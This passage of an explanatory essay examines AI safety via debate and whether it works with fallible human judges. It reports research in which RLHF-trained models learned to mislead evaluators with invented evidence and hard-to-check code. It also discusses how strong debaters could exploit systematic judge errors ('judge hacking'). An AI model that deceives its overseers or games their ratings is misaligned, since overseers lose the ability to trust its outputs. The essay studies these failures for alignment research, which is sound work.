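# Whether AI debate can work as an alignment method when human judges are not ideal Bayesian reasoners

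## The debate proposal and its human judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI, as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training reinforces what the winner did and discourages what the loser did. The two systems learn what people want only through the judge, so the method depends heavily on how well the judge evaluates their arguments.

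### Where human feedback stops working

Developers already train AI systems on human judgement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This trains the system to win approval, which is a fair stand-in for quality when people can tell good work from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observed in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot tell, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

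Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval of a model's output can differ from its quality. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while their correctness hardly changed. People also became worse at catching mistakes. In one version of the question-answering task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write less readable code that still passed the simple tests its evaluators tended to try. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead. Both models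 are tiny by present standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. The mechanism is more general, because training on human ratings cannot penalise an error that the rater misses.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The general strategy is to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

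Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by applying that strategy to progressively harder tasks. A person can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder cases, an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to notice, and a second AI system might help by pointing them out. But its criticism may be wrong, in which case someone has to explain why, and that explanation may also be flawed. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until the person has enough information to decide.

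### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater's reward is its chance of winning, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for instance that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". The reward in the last step makes the game zero-sum, which matters for safety because it gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. If the rules rewarded both debaters when both seemed honest, they would have a reason to agree on a consistent pair of lies, because the judge has no independent test of honesty.

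The model trains by self-play, debating a copy of itself and improving as its opponent improves. AI systems mastered the board game Go this way. Self-play also keeps the sides evenly matched, which the method needs because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent was unable to refute. After training, the debate can be skipped, and the model gives the user the answer it would have opened with. People are too slow to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues expected another model to learn from human verdicts and decide most of the debates. Any habit of the human judges, good or bad, would then affect far more debates than the judges read.

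In the original game, both debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement and another defend a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Assigning sides makes the outcome informative, because if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained to win should end up honest.

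### Alaska or Bali

The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Alaska then seems the better choice, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

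The judge in this story felt ready to decide after Bob's opening and again after Alice's objection, but deciding the second time would have been a mistake. The debate therefore ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels confident. A debater who changes their answer also loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

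A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, flights, jet lag, cost and weather, with replies to each point and replies to those replies. These arguments form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, sketched another path through the same tree. The debater for Alaska complains that Bali is far too hot, and the opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The debater answers that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the opponent points out that it is January, so Alaska loses on this path too.

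The verdict on passports is evidence about the whole tree, even though the judge hears nothing about the heat, because Alice chose which argument to make. A skilled Alice would have complained about the heat if that had given her a better chance of winning, so her defeat on passports suggests that she would have lost with other arguments too. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two Go professionals play a single game. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score, and so learns something about which player is better.

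This inference weakens if the debaters are poor at predicting which arguments will succeed. AI debate also places an unusual demand on the judge. In competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, but in AI debate refuting one point is enough, because otherwise the debaters would have to work through every branch. Suppose Bob makes a moving argument and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge should count that against Bob, but may well still believe him because of the argument Alice left unanswered.

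### The claim that lying is harder

The method's central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own.

The reason for believing the claim is easiest to see in a game that Irving and two co-authors played informally. Two people look at a photograph and argue, before a judge who cannot see it, about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green and calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above and below the spot. Each lie needs another to support it, and each new lie concerns a smaller patch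 of the picture, until a single pixel settles the dispute. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game. Irving and Askell were later more cautious, because people are bad at inventing details quickly and an AI system might not be.

The 2018 paper's one formal experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest program couldn't show the dark gap that would have ruled out an 8.

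An analogy with complexity theory also supports the central claim, but it models judges as "limited but free of error". Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether the claim holds for people is an empirical question.

### Consultancy

To test whether the argument between two debaters adds anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI (or a person in its place) argues to the judge for one answer, right or wrong. The judge can ask questions, but no opponent responds to the consultant. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person must evaluate one expert who may be unreliable. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, and doubled the consultant's word limit so that judges could read as much per round as they could in debate.

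Such experiments measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. Michael and colleagues used questions about short stories that the judge had not read, with experienced human debaters in place of AI systems. Judge accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

Consultancy is an artificial baseline in one respect. A judge would be right half the time by always believing the consultant, whereas a person who always believed a capable AI system in ordinary use would be right much more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that comparing debate with consultancy therefore does not directly test the separate danger that people who know a model is usually right will trust it when it is wrong.

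### What an ideal judge would do

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky (2016) uses a medical test as an example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%.

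A judge could in principle treat everything in a debate this way, including what the debaters leave out. Alice's silence about expedited passports is strong evidence for Bali if she would almost certainly have found a good reply had there been one, but weak evidence if she often overlooks good replies. To get the likelihood ratio right, the judge needs a fairly accurate idea of how skilled the debaters are.

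An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts from accurate prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule on everything observed, without error or limits on computation. Bayesian philosophers don't always require this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists two main elements, degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and a rule for revising them on new evidence, and a reasoner could satisfy both while starting from badly mistaken priors. No person can meet even this weaker standard, because strictly obeying the laws of probability means being certain of every logical truth without needing a proof.

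One objection to debate is that it works only if the judge weighs evidence as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, and people do not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw in an opponent's argument is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Irving and colleagues had themselves asked whether any argument from one debater would convince a judge who already believed the other's false opening statement. Training makes the judge's errors matter more, because the debaters learn to use whatever arguments win. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that would extend the reach of a strong judge but magnify the biases of a weak one.

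There are two main responses to judges' errors. The first is to have better AI reasoners find the judge's likely mistakes and explain them before the verdict. The second is to give people more time to deliberate, which might make their judgments much better. UK AISI lists both AI assistance for raters and extra time for reflection among its open research problems.

Whether to trust debate with real judges depends on how well people perform, what each response can add, how much error a procedure can tolerate, and what happens to verdicts once debaters train on them. This evidence is hard to interpret without a standard for comparison, so the first question is what the game requires a judge to be able to do.

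## Stating what the judge must be able to do

In the original argument for debate, Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a computer program that has time only for simple tasks but never makes a mistake. The argument does not require the judge to hold or update probabilities.

### A limited judge who makes no errors

The argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. It models the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists treat this as a rough limit on feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the theory describes how hard a problem they can settle in front of this judge.

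A judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P, which have polynomial-time solutions. If a single AI system proposes solutions for the judge to check, the two can also solve the problems in NP. Finding a school timetable without clashes may take enormous work, for example, but checking one is quick. An opponent extends the range further. Alice now wins if she can make a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies, and each further round adds another layer of the same kind:

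there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, Bob chooses the statements in between, and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer.

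Their example of counting prime numbers shows why such a weak judge can be enough. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two new claims is too, and Bob chooses which to dispute. Alice then splits that claim in the same way, and they repeat the process until they are arguing about a single number.

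| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | What the judge checks | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 0 + 1 = 1 | 15 |
| 15 | 1 | | 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses | |

The judge does four small additions and tests one number. The judge never counts the primes, estimates how trustworthy either debater is, or forms a view about the original question. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds are enough for all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. If Alice gives the true count and splits it truthfully, Bob has no winning reply.

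The same example shows how a single mistake by the judge can lead to the wrong verdict. There are 31 primes below 128. Suppose the judge classifies all these numbers correctly except 91, which the judge thinks is prime. Alice can claim there are 32 primes and, at each split, assign the extra one to the half that contains 91. Her other claims are all true, so Bob can only follow the false one down to 91, where the judge rules for Alice. The judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers but still gives the wrong verdict, because the debaters choose which number the judge has to test.

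A person judging an ordinary conversation has an advantage over this program, because Bob could point out that 91 is 7 × 13, and the judge would then only have to multiply. So a human judge needs to get the final dispute right after hearing the honest side's best explanation, but doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

Later theory still assumes a judge who makes no errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question and whose answers the procedure takes as given. Other results concern how rarely a procedure needs to consult a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, the judge reads only a tiny part of the transcript. The people in these models answer questions without updating on evidence, and the theory depends on their answers being right.

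Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" because they did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise two further doubts in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. They also expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people have not learned, and less by raw computation.

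In the same paper, Lechner and colleagues prove a theorem about fallible judges. They model training as a long series of questions on which the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. Let d be the number of wrong answers that the best learner gives in the worst case when the judge is flawless. If the judge's feedback is wrong in k rounds, there are problems on which every learner gives a number of wrong answers proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k false ones, the number of mistakes stays close to k once k is large. Debate is more fragile because a learner who never sees the correct answers has trouble telling which verdicts to disregard. These are worst cases, and the debaters in this part of the paper cooperate, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how much damage a typical judge's errors would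 do. But it shows that a low error rate in the judge's verdicts does not guarantee a low error rate in what the system learns.

### A judge who uses Bayes' rule

Many disputes end in evidence that the judge has to weigh, rather than in something as definite as whether 15 is prime. A Bayesian judge is a natural model for these disputes. Kovařík and Carey (2019) developed a model of this kind, called feature debate, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*.

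In their model, a world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. If the world is a photograph, the features are its pixels. A probability distribution gives the chance of each possible world. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the photograph shows a cat, the number is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Both debaters see the whole world and state their answers. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them. A debater gains nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge works out the conditional expectation of the quantity, which is its average over all the worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by probability. For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability of yes. The debater whose answer is closer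 to the judge's figure wins by the difference between the two distances. If the judge arrives at 0.7 after Alice said 0.9 and Bob said 0.2, Alice is off by 0.2 and Bob by 0.5, so Alice scores 0.3 and Bob −0.3.

This judge starts with accurate priors and updates without mistakes, but is not quite an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Kovařík and Carey note that the judge treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, and ignores that the debaters picked them to win.

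Such a judge always reaches the truth if the answer depends on no more than N features, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the judge can be completely wrong. Suppose a claim is true only if ten separate conditions all hold, and each had an even chance of holding. All ten hold, but the honest debater has only eight turns, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. After seeing eight conditions confirmed, the judge gives the claim a probability of one in four, which is correct given what the judge has seen.

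Kovařík and Carey describe other questions on which this judge fails. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, each revealed feature can reverse the judge's view, and whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater can also make the honest one use up turns answering objections that sound serious but have good answers. Some of these failures occur because the model is simple. Its debaters can reveal features but cannot make and defend a broader claim, such as that a certain patch is the cat's ear. Kovařík and Carey expected such claims to make debates shorter and lies harder to sustain. They also suggested a warning sign that an experimenter can look for without knowing the right answer: if changing the order of the speakers would often change who wins, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

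### Nine clues

Feature debate becomes simpler when the pieces of evidence are independent, so that learning one does not change how strongly another supports an answer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios

Each debater then does best by revealing the strongest evidence for its own side. The judge's final error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the evidence each side did not have time to present.

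Suppose there are nine independent clues, each of which doubles the odds of the answer it supports. Six support the true answer and three support the false one, and the judge starts with even odds. After the judge has seen all nine clues, the odds of the true answer have doubled six times and halved three times, so they end at 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

If each debater can present only two clues, the clues cancel out and the judge stays at 50%. The judge never sees the true side's other four clues or the false side's other one. If each debater can present up to four clues, the true side presents four and the false side presents all three of its clues. A judge who considers only the clues presented sees one more for the true answer, which makes the odds 2 to 1, or a 67% probability.

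Another judge might know that there are nine clues in all. The false side would have presented a fourth clue if it had one, so it must have only three, and the other six must support its opponent. This judge reaches 89% even though two of the clues are never presented. The improvement comes from treating silence as evidence, which an ideal Bayesian reasoner does and the judge in feature debate does not. But if each side can present only two clues, neither debater runs out, and knowing the total does not help.

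To see how much a judge's own errors matter, let every clue come out and vary the judge.

| How the judge treats the nine clues | Odds of the true answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs them correctly, starting from even odds | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Gives every clue half its proper weight | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |
| Weighs them correctly, but starts at 16 to 1 against the true answer | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Gives half weight only to clues for the true answer | 1 to 1 | 50% |

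Giving a clue half weight means halving the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so it takes two clues to double the odds. The judge who does this breaks Bayes' rule on all nine clues but still favours the true answer, while the judge with the hostile prior follows the rule exactly and favours the false one. Kovařík and Carey proposed using such biased priors to study imperfect judges, and warned that their worst cases might become the norm with a judge like this.

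An error therefore changes the winner mainly when it favours one side. A judge who underrates or overrates all evidence equally will be too cautious or too confident, but will still lean the right way if they start from even odds. But a judge who underrates only the evidence for unwelcome conclusions can lean the wrong way even after hearing everything. Errors that affect both sides equally still matter when the question asks for a probability. In feature debate, a debater's best answer is whatever the judge will end up believing, so the overcautious judge in the table would train the debaters to say 74% when the evidence supports 89%.

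The objection that debate relies on Bayesian judges applies to some of the theory. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), for example, assumes that the judge decides by adding up log-likelihood ratios and that each debater can shift the total by only a limited amount. It makes these assumptions to analyse debates about uncertain evidence, and the PSPACE argument does not use them.

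### A threshold of judging ability

Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE argument that there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell combined this idea with their picture of debate as an amplifier. In their model, debate works for judges above the threshold and fails for judges below it.

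The nine clues show how a threshold might arise. Suppose a judge gives full weight to clues for the false answer but only a fraction a of their proper weight to clues for the true one. The balance in favour of the truth is then 6a − 3, which is positive only if a is above one half. A judge with a = 0.55 ends up 55% confident in the true answer, and a judge with a = 0.45 ends up 45% confident. If the debate were ten times as long, with 60 clues for the true answer and 30 for the false one, the same extra evidence would raise the first judge's confidence to 89% and lower the second's to 11%.

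Irving and Askell described their model as "only intuition" and gave two ways it could fail. There might be a wide middle region where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, and the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The clues illustrate both problems. In the short debate, the two judges ended up only ten percentage points apart. If the clues had split five to four instead of six to three, a judge would have needed a value of a above 0.8, whereas with a split of eight to one, anything above 0.125 would have been enough. The same person could therefore judge lopsided questions well enough but do harm on close ones.

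Recent experiments give some support to the idea of a threshold. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through debate and weaker AI models did not, which is what a threshold would produce. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improves on consultancy when an AI judge's capability is above a threshold. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

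The results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) show no single threshold of general ability above which debate helps a judge. On programming, debate helped a judge that could solve 65% of the problems on its own, but not judges that could solve 59% and 52%. On logic puzzles, it helped judges that could solve only 13% and 29%. Two other conditions separated the successes from the failures: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. The paper covers only five pairings of debater and judge, too few to establish a general rule, but its results suggest that part of what a judge needs is a habit of checking claims, which a measure of overall ability could miss.

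### Deciding who deserves the win

Training can work badly if the judge rules for whichever answer looks more likely to be true at the time.

In the example of the primes below 16, suppose Alice gives the correct total of six but wrongly splits it into three and three. Bob disputes the upper half, which contains two primes, and Alice eventually has to defend a number that is not prime. Under the rules of the counting game she loses, even though her answer was right. A judge who ruled for the more likely answer might let her win, since one false claim is weak evidence against her total and nothing has tested Bob's. But then Alice would have no reason to learn to split her totals truthfully, and without truthful splits the judge cannot check a total that is too large to count. The counting game gives the win to the better argument, and it finds the right answer because only a true answer has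 an argument that survives every challenge.

If the judge rules for the likelier answer, this causes different problems at different stages of training. Early on, both debaters make many false statements, so the judge learns little about whose answer is right when one false statement is exposed. A debater who learns to expose falsehoods may therefore gain almost nothing from it.

If the debaters choose their own answers and Alice goes first, then late in training she will usually take the true answer and leave Bob with a false one. A judge who knows this should believe Alice from the start and assume that Bob's objections are probably misleading. Alice can then defend her answer carelessly and still win, so the verdicts are accurate but give her little reason to argue honestly, which makes them poor training feedback. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would be especially prone to this because it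 would make full use of Alice's record. Assigning the two answers at random, as most experiments do, removes the problem. Hiding from the judge which debater answered first would also help, as long as the debaters could not reveal it themselves.

Some simple alternatives fail too. If the judge accepts every unanswered claim as true, the last speaker can make false claims without being challenged. If the first debater to state a recognisable falsehood loses, the safest strategy is to say very little. Alice could announce her total and refuse to split it, leaving Bob with nothing specific to attack.

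A more promising rule makes the debaters settle one disagreement at a time. When they disagree about a claim that supports an answer, they spend their remaining turns on that claim alone, and the result decides the whole debate. If neither debater challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in the remaining turns. When no turns remain, the judge relies on their own opinion. The rule brings an ordinary debate closer to the counting game and rewards debaters for giving reasons that their opponents can test. It doesn't settle how confident the judge should be in a claim that has survived only a short challenge.

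The choice of rule can also compensate for the judge seeing only a little of the evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually accompanied higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 historical cases for one answer, and a rival can cite eight for the other. The politician does not know which economist has more cases and has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so at face value the debate is a tie, like the nine-clue debate with two clues per side.

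The politician can break the tie with a test that favours whoever has more cases to choose from. For instance, the politician could announce in advance that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have suitable ones. Heckett and Conitzer's more exact rule uses sets of four cases. The first economist can form 35,960 sets and the second only 70. The politician randomly marks some sets as preferred and randomly chooses which economist will win for each possible pair of preferred sets. If both economists know the rule and each other's cases, the better-supported side wins more than 99.99% of the time. If they don't know each other's cases, the politician can rank all the possible sets at random and choose whoever presents the higher-ranked one. With these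 numbers, that picks the right side about 99.8% of the time.

These rules shift the difficult reasoning from the judge to the debate's designer. The designer needs to know which situations are possible and how likely each one is. Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general. The judge only has to check a few cases and look up the result, but must also follow the announced rule when it seems arbitrary, even if the losing economist's four examples were more impressive.

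## Asking whether strong debaters can exploit human errors

In the prime-counting game, Alice could win with a false total because the judge believed that 91 was prime. The example assumed that Alice knew about this mistake. An AI debater would have to discover a real judge's mistakes, and the most serious objection to debate is that the debater would do so during training.

### The argument from search

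The objection has four premises:

1. People make systematic errors when they evaluate arguments, meaning that they make the same mistakes in the same direction each time.
2. Training reinforces whatever wins, whether a debater wins by being right or by exploiting an error.
3. A strong enough search for winning arguments will find the ones that exploit the judge's errors.
4. These errors help the debater with the false answer more than the debater with the true one, even after each has replied to the other.

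If all four are true, enough training will produce debaters that win false cases by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. Random errors would not have this effect because they are as likely to favour one side as the other, so they average out over many verdicts and a debater cannot learn to use them.

A critic only needs to show that people make some errors that favour false claims and that debaters can find those errors. The critic doesn't need to claim that debate requires an ideal Bayesian judge, since none of the objection's premises involves Bayes' rule.

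Under the rules of the game, training reinforces whatever wins. Wen and colleagues saw this happen even without an opponent, as their models learned to win approval for wrong answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect that training will find human errors that debaters can exploit. It argues that when AI agents do alignment research for people to review, optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. It adds that the agents' errors may not resemble human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience of checking human work less useful.

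### A search against one human rater

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) called debate probably the most exciting existing direction in AI safety. One reason was Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's view that human reasoning evolved more for justifying ourselves to others and evaluating their arguments than for solitary thought. If so, contests between persuaders and listeners shaped reasoning from the start, yet people can still use it to do science. Ngo took this as a sign that debate could lead towards the truth even if the training incentives were not quite right.

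In a reply comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much less hopeful lesson from the same history. If people's resistance to bad arguments evolved against human persuaders, it should be about strong enough to cope with human persuaders. He wrote that the ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search" and will break down beyond that.

The comment describes an AI system that writes sentences and tries to get the highest scores it can from a person, who rates each sentence from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. Yudkowsky set aside other dangers, such as the system taking control of the scoring, to ask what would go wrong if the system did exactly what its designers intended. The system is useful only if its sentences score higher than a person's would. To achieve this, it must search harder for high scores than a person does, which tests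 the rater's judgement harder than other people ever have.

Yudkowsky compared this to an early web search engine that looks for omelet recipes by counting how often a page contains the word "omelet". This works at first, because pages that use the word often are usually about omelets. Then spammers fill their advertisements with the word, and the count, which was a good guide to the pages people happened to have written, fails on pages written in order to be found.

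Another of Yudkowsky's examples is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program writes repeatedly to one part of a computer's memory until a protected bit nearby flips. Someone who didn't know the trick could read the attacking code without seeing why it would work. A judge might likewise read a manipulative argument carefully without noticing anything wrong with it. Yudkowsky concluded that a strong enough search against human ratings will almost certainly break the person giving them, even if we don't know the method in advance.

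These analogies make it plausible that a breaking point exists, but they don't show where it is. Debaters somewhat better than the best human advocates might already be past it, or it might be far beyond any system that developers would train this way.

### What a high score is worth

Yudkowsky also gave a small calculation. Suppose that the score a person gives a sentence is its true value plus an error:

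u = v + d

Here u is the score, v is the true value and d is the error. If v and d are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average true value of sentences with a given score is:

average v = u × (variance of v) ÷ (variance of v + variance of d)

Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average. If true value and error both have a variance of 1, sentences that score 3 have an average true value of 1.5, and error accounts for the other 1.5. If the error has a variance of 10 instead, sentences that score 11 have an average true value of only 1, and error accounts for the other 10.

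Yudkowsky pointed out that the sentences that look best are still better than average, though not as good as they look. In this model, a harder search also keeps finding better sentences, because the average true value always rises with the score. The calculation explains why a high score exaggerates quality, but it does not show that a harder search makes the judge fail.

Yudkowsky also assumed that the rater judges some kinds of arguments much less reliably than others. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 arguments are ordinary, and that their true value and the rater's error both have a variance of 1. The remaining one in 1,000 is of a strange kind that people judge very badly. Its true value also has a variance of 1, but the rater's error has a variance of 99.

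| Score | Share of arguments with this score that are strange | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 6% | 2.35 |
| 6 | 49% | 1.56 |
| 7 | 96% | 0.21 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.08 |

Up to a score of about 5, a higher score means a better argument. Above that, the strange arguments predominate and the true value falls sharply, until an argument that scores 8 is barely better than one picked at random.

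Only about one argument in 4,700 scores above 8. A speaker who picks the best of ten arguments will almost never find one that scores this high, so an experimenter who tested the judge with such speakers would conclude that the scores were reliable. A system that considers 10,000 arguments should find about two, and will use the one that scores highest. A judge who does well in experiments with weak debaters could therefore still do badly with strong ones.

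### When the opponent searches too

Yudkowsky's model has one AI system and one rater, which makes it closer to ordinary human feedback, or to consultancy, than to debate. In a debate the judge compares two arguments, and both debaters have searched for the most convincing thing to say. The true side wins if:

(v of the true side − v of the false side) + (d of the true side − d of the false side) > 0

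If the judge overrates both arguments by the same amount, the errors cancel. To see what happens when they don't, suppose the true side's argument is better by 1 and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with the variances Yudkowsky used.

| How often the true side wins | Error variance of 1 | Error variance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The errors favour neither side on average | 76% | 59% |
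| The errors favour the false side by 2 on average | 24% | 41% |

Large errors that favour neither side make judges' verdicts close to a coin toss, but the true side still wins more often than it loses. Training on enough of these verdicts should still push the debaters towards true answers, though slowly. If the errors favour the false side by enough to outweigh its weaker argument, training pushes the debaters towards false answers, and more debates reinforce this. The case against debate therefore depends on whether judges' errors favour the false side after both sides have spoken.

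Self-play gives some reason to think that strong debaters would not exploit human errors, because a trick that one copy of the model has learned is usually available to the other, which can use it too or warn the judge about it. However, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights and training data may make AI systems' outputs more alike than different people's. Two copies of a model may therefore overlook the same mistake, and neither will mention it to the judge.

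Some errors, however, favour a particular answer whatever the debaters do. A judge who finds the truth unwelcome or hard to picture will lean towards the alternative, and the honest debater cannot use that bias. Questions usually have many wrong answers, so a dishonest debater who chooses its own answer can also pick the one the judge is most likely to believe.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Ngo's post, argued that the comparison with Go hides this problem. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the players only need to search for good moves. A debate has no such rules apart from the judge's sense of what makes an argument good. If that sense has weaknesses, the debaters will look for them as they search for winning arguments. Steiner added that no stone in Go can change the board so that the opponent cannot win, whereas debate's supporters have to hope that no statement can change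 a judge in this way. A statement that persuades the judge to distrust everything the other side says next might come close.

A third commenter, Rafael Harth, asked whether it would help to train debaters only on physics and mathematics and then ask them for a provably secure way to align AI. Steiner thought a more objective subject would help, but that some ways of arguing might still win by what people would consider cheating. Steiner said that watching debates between superhuman litigators could settle the matter, but acknowledged that this was a very high bar.

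### Giving debaters less to work with

Several of debate's defences limit what a debater can show the judge. Irving and colleagues keep statements short, which is possible because a debate follows only one branch of the argument. They argue that debaters can shorten even a single long chain of reasoning by splitting it in half and disputing one half, as in the prime-counting game.

They treat long answers in a similar way. If the question asks for a 100-page report, each debater commits to a full report but reveals only small parts during the debate. If Bob's report would do harm, Alice can warn the judge while most of it is still hidden. The judge therefore sees less of Bob's report than someone who had to read and rate all of it.

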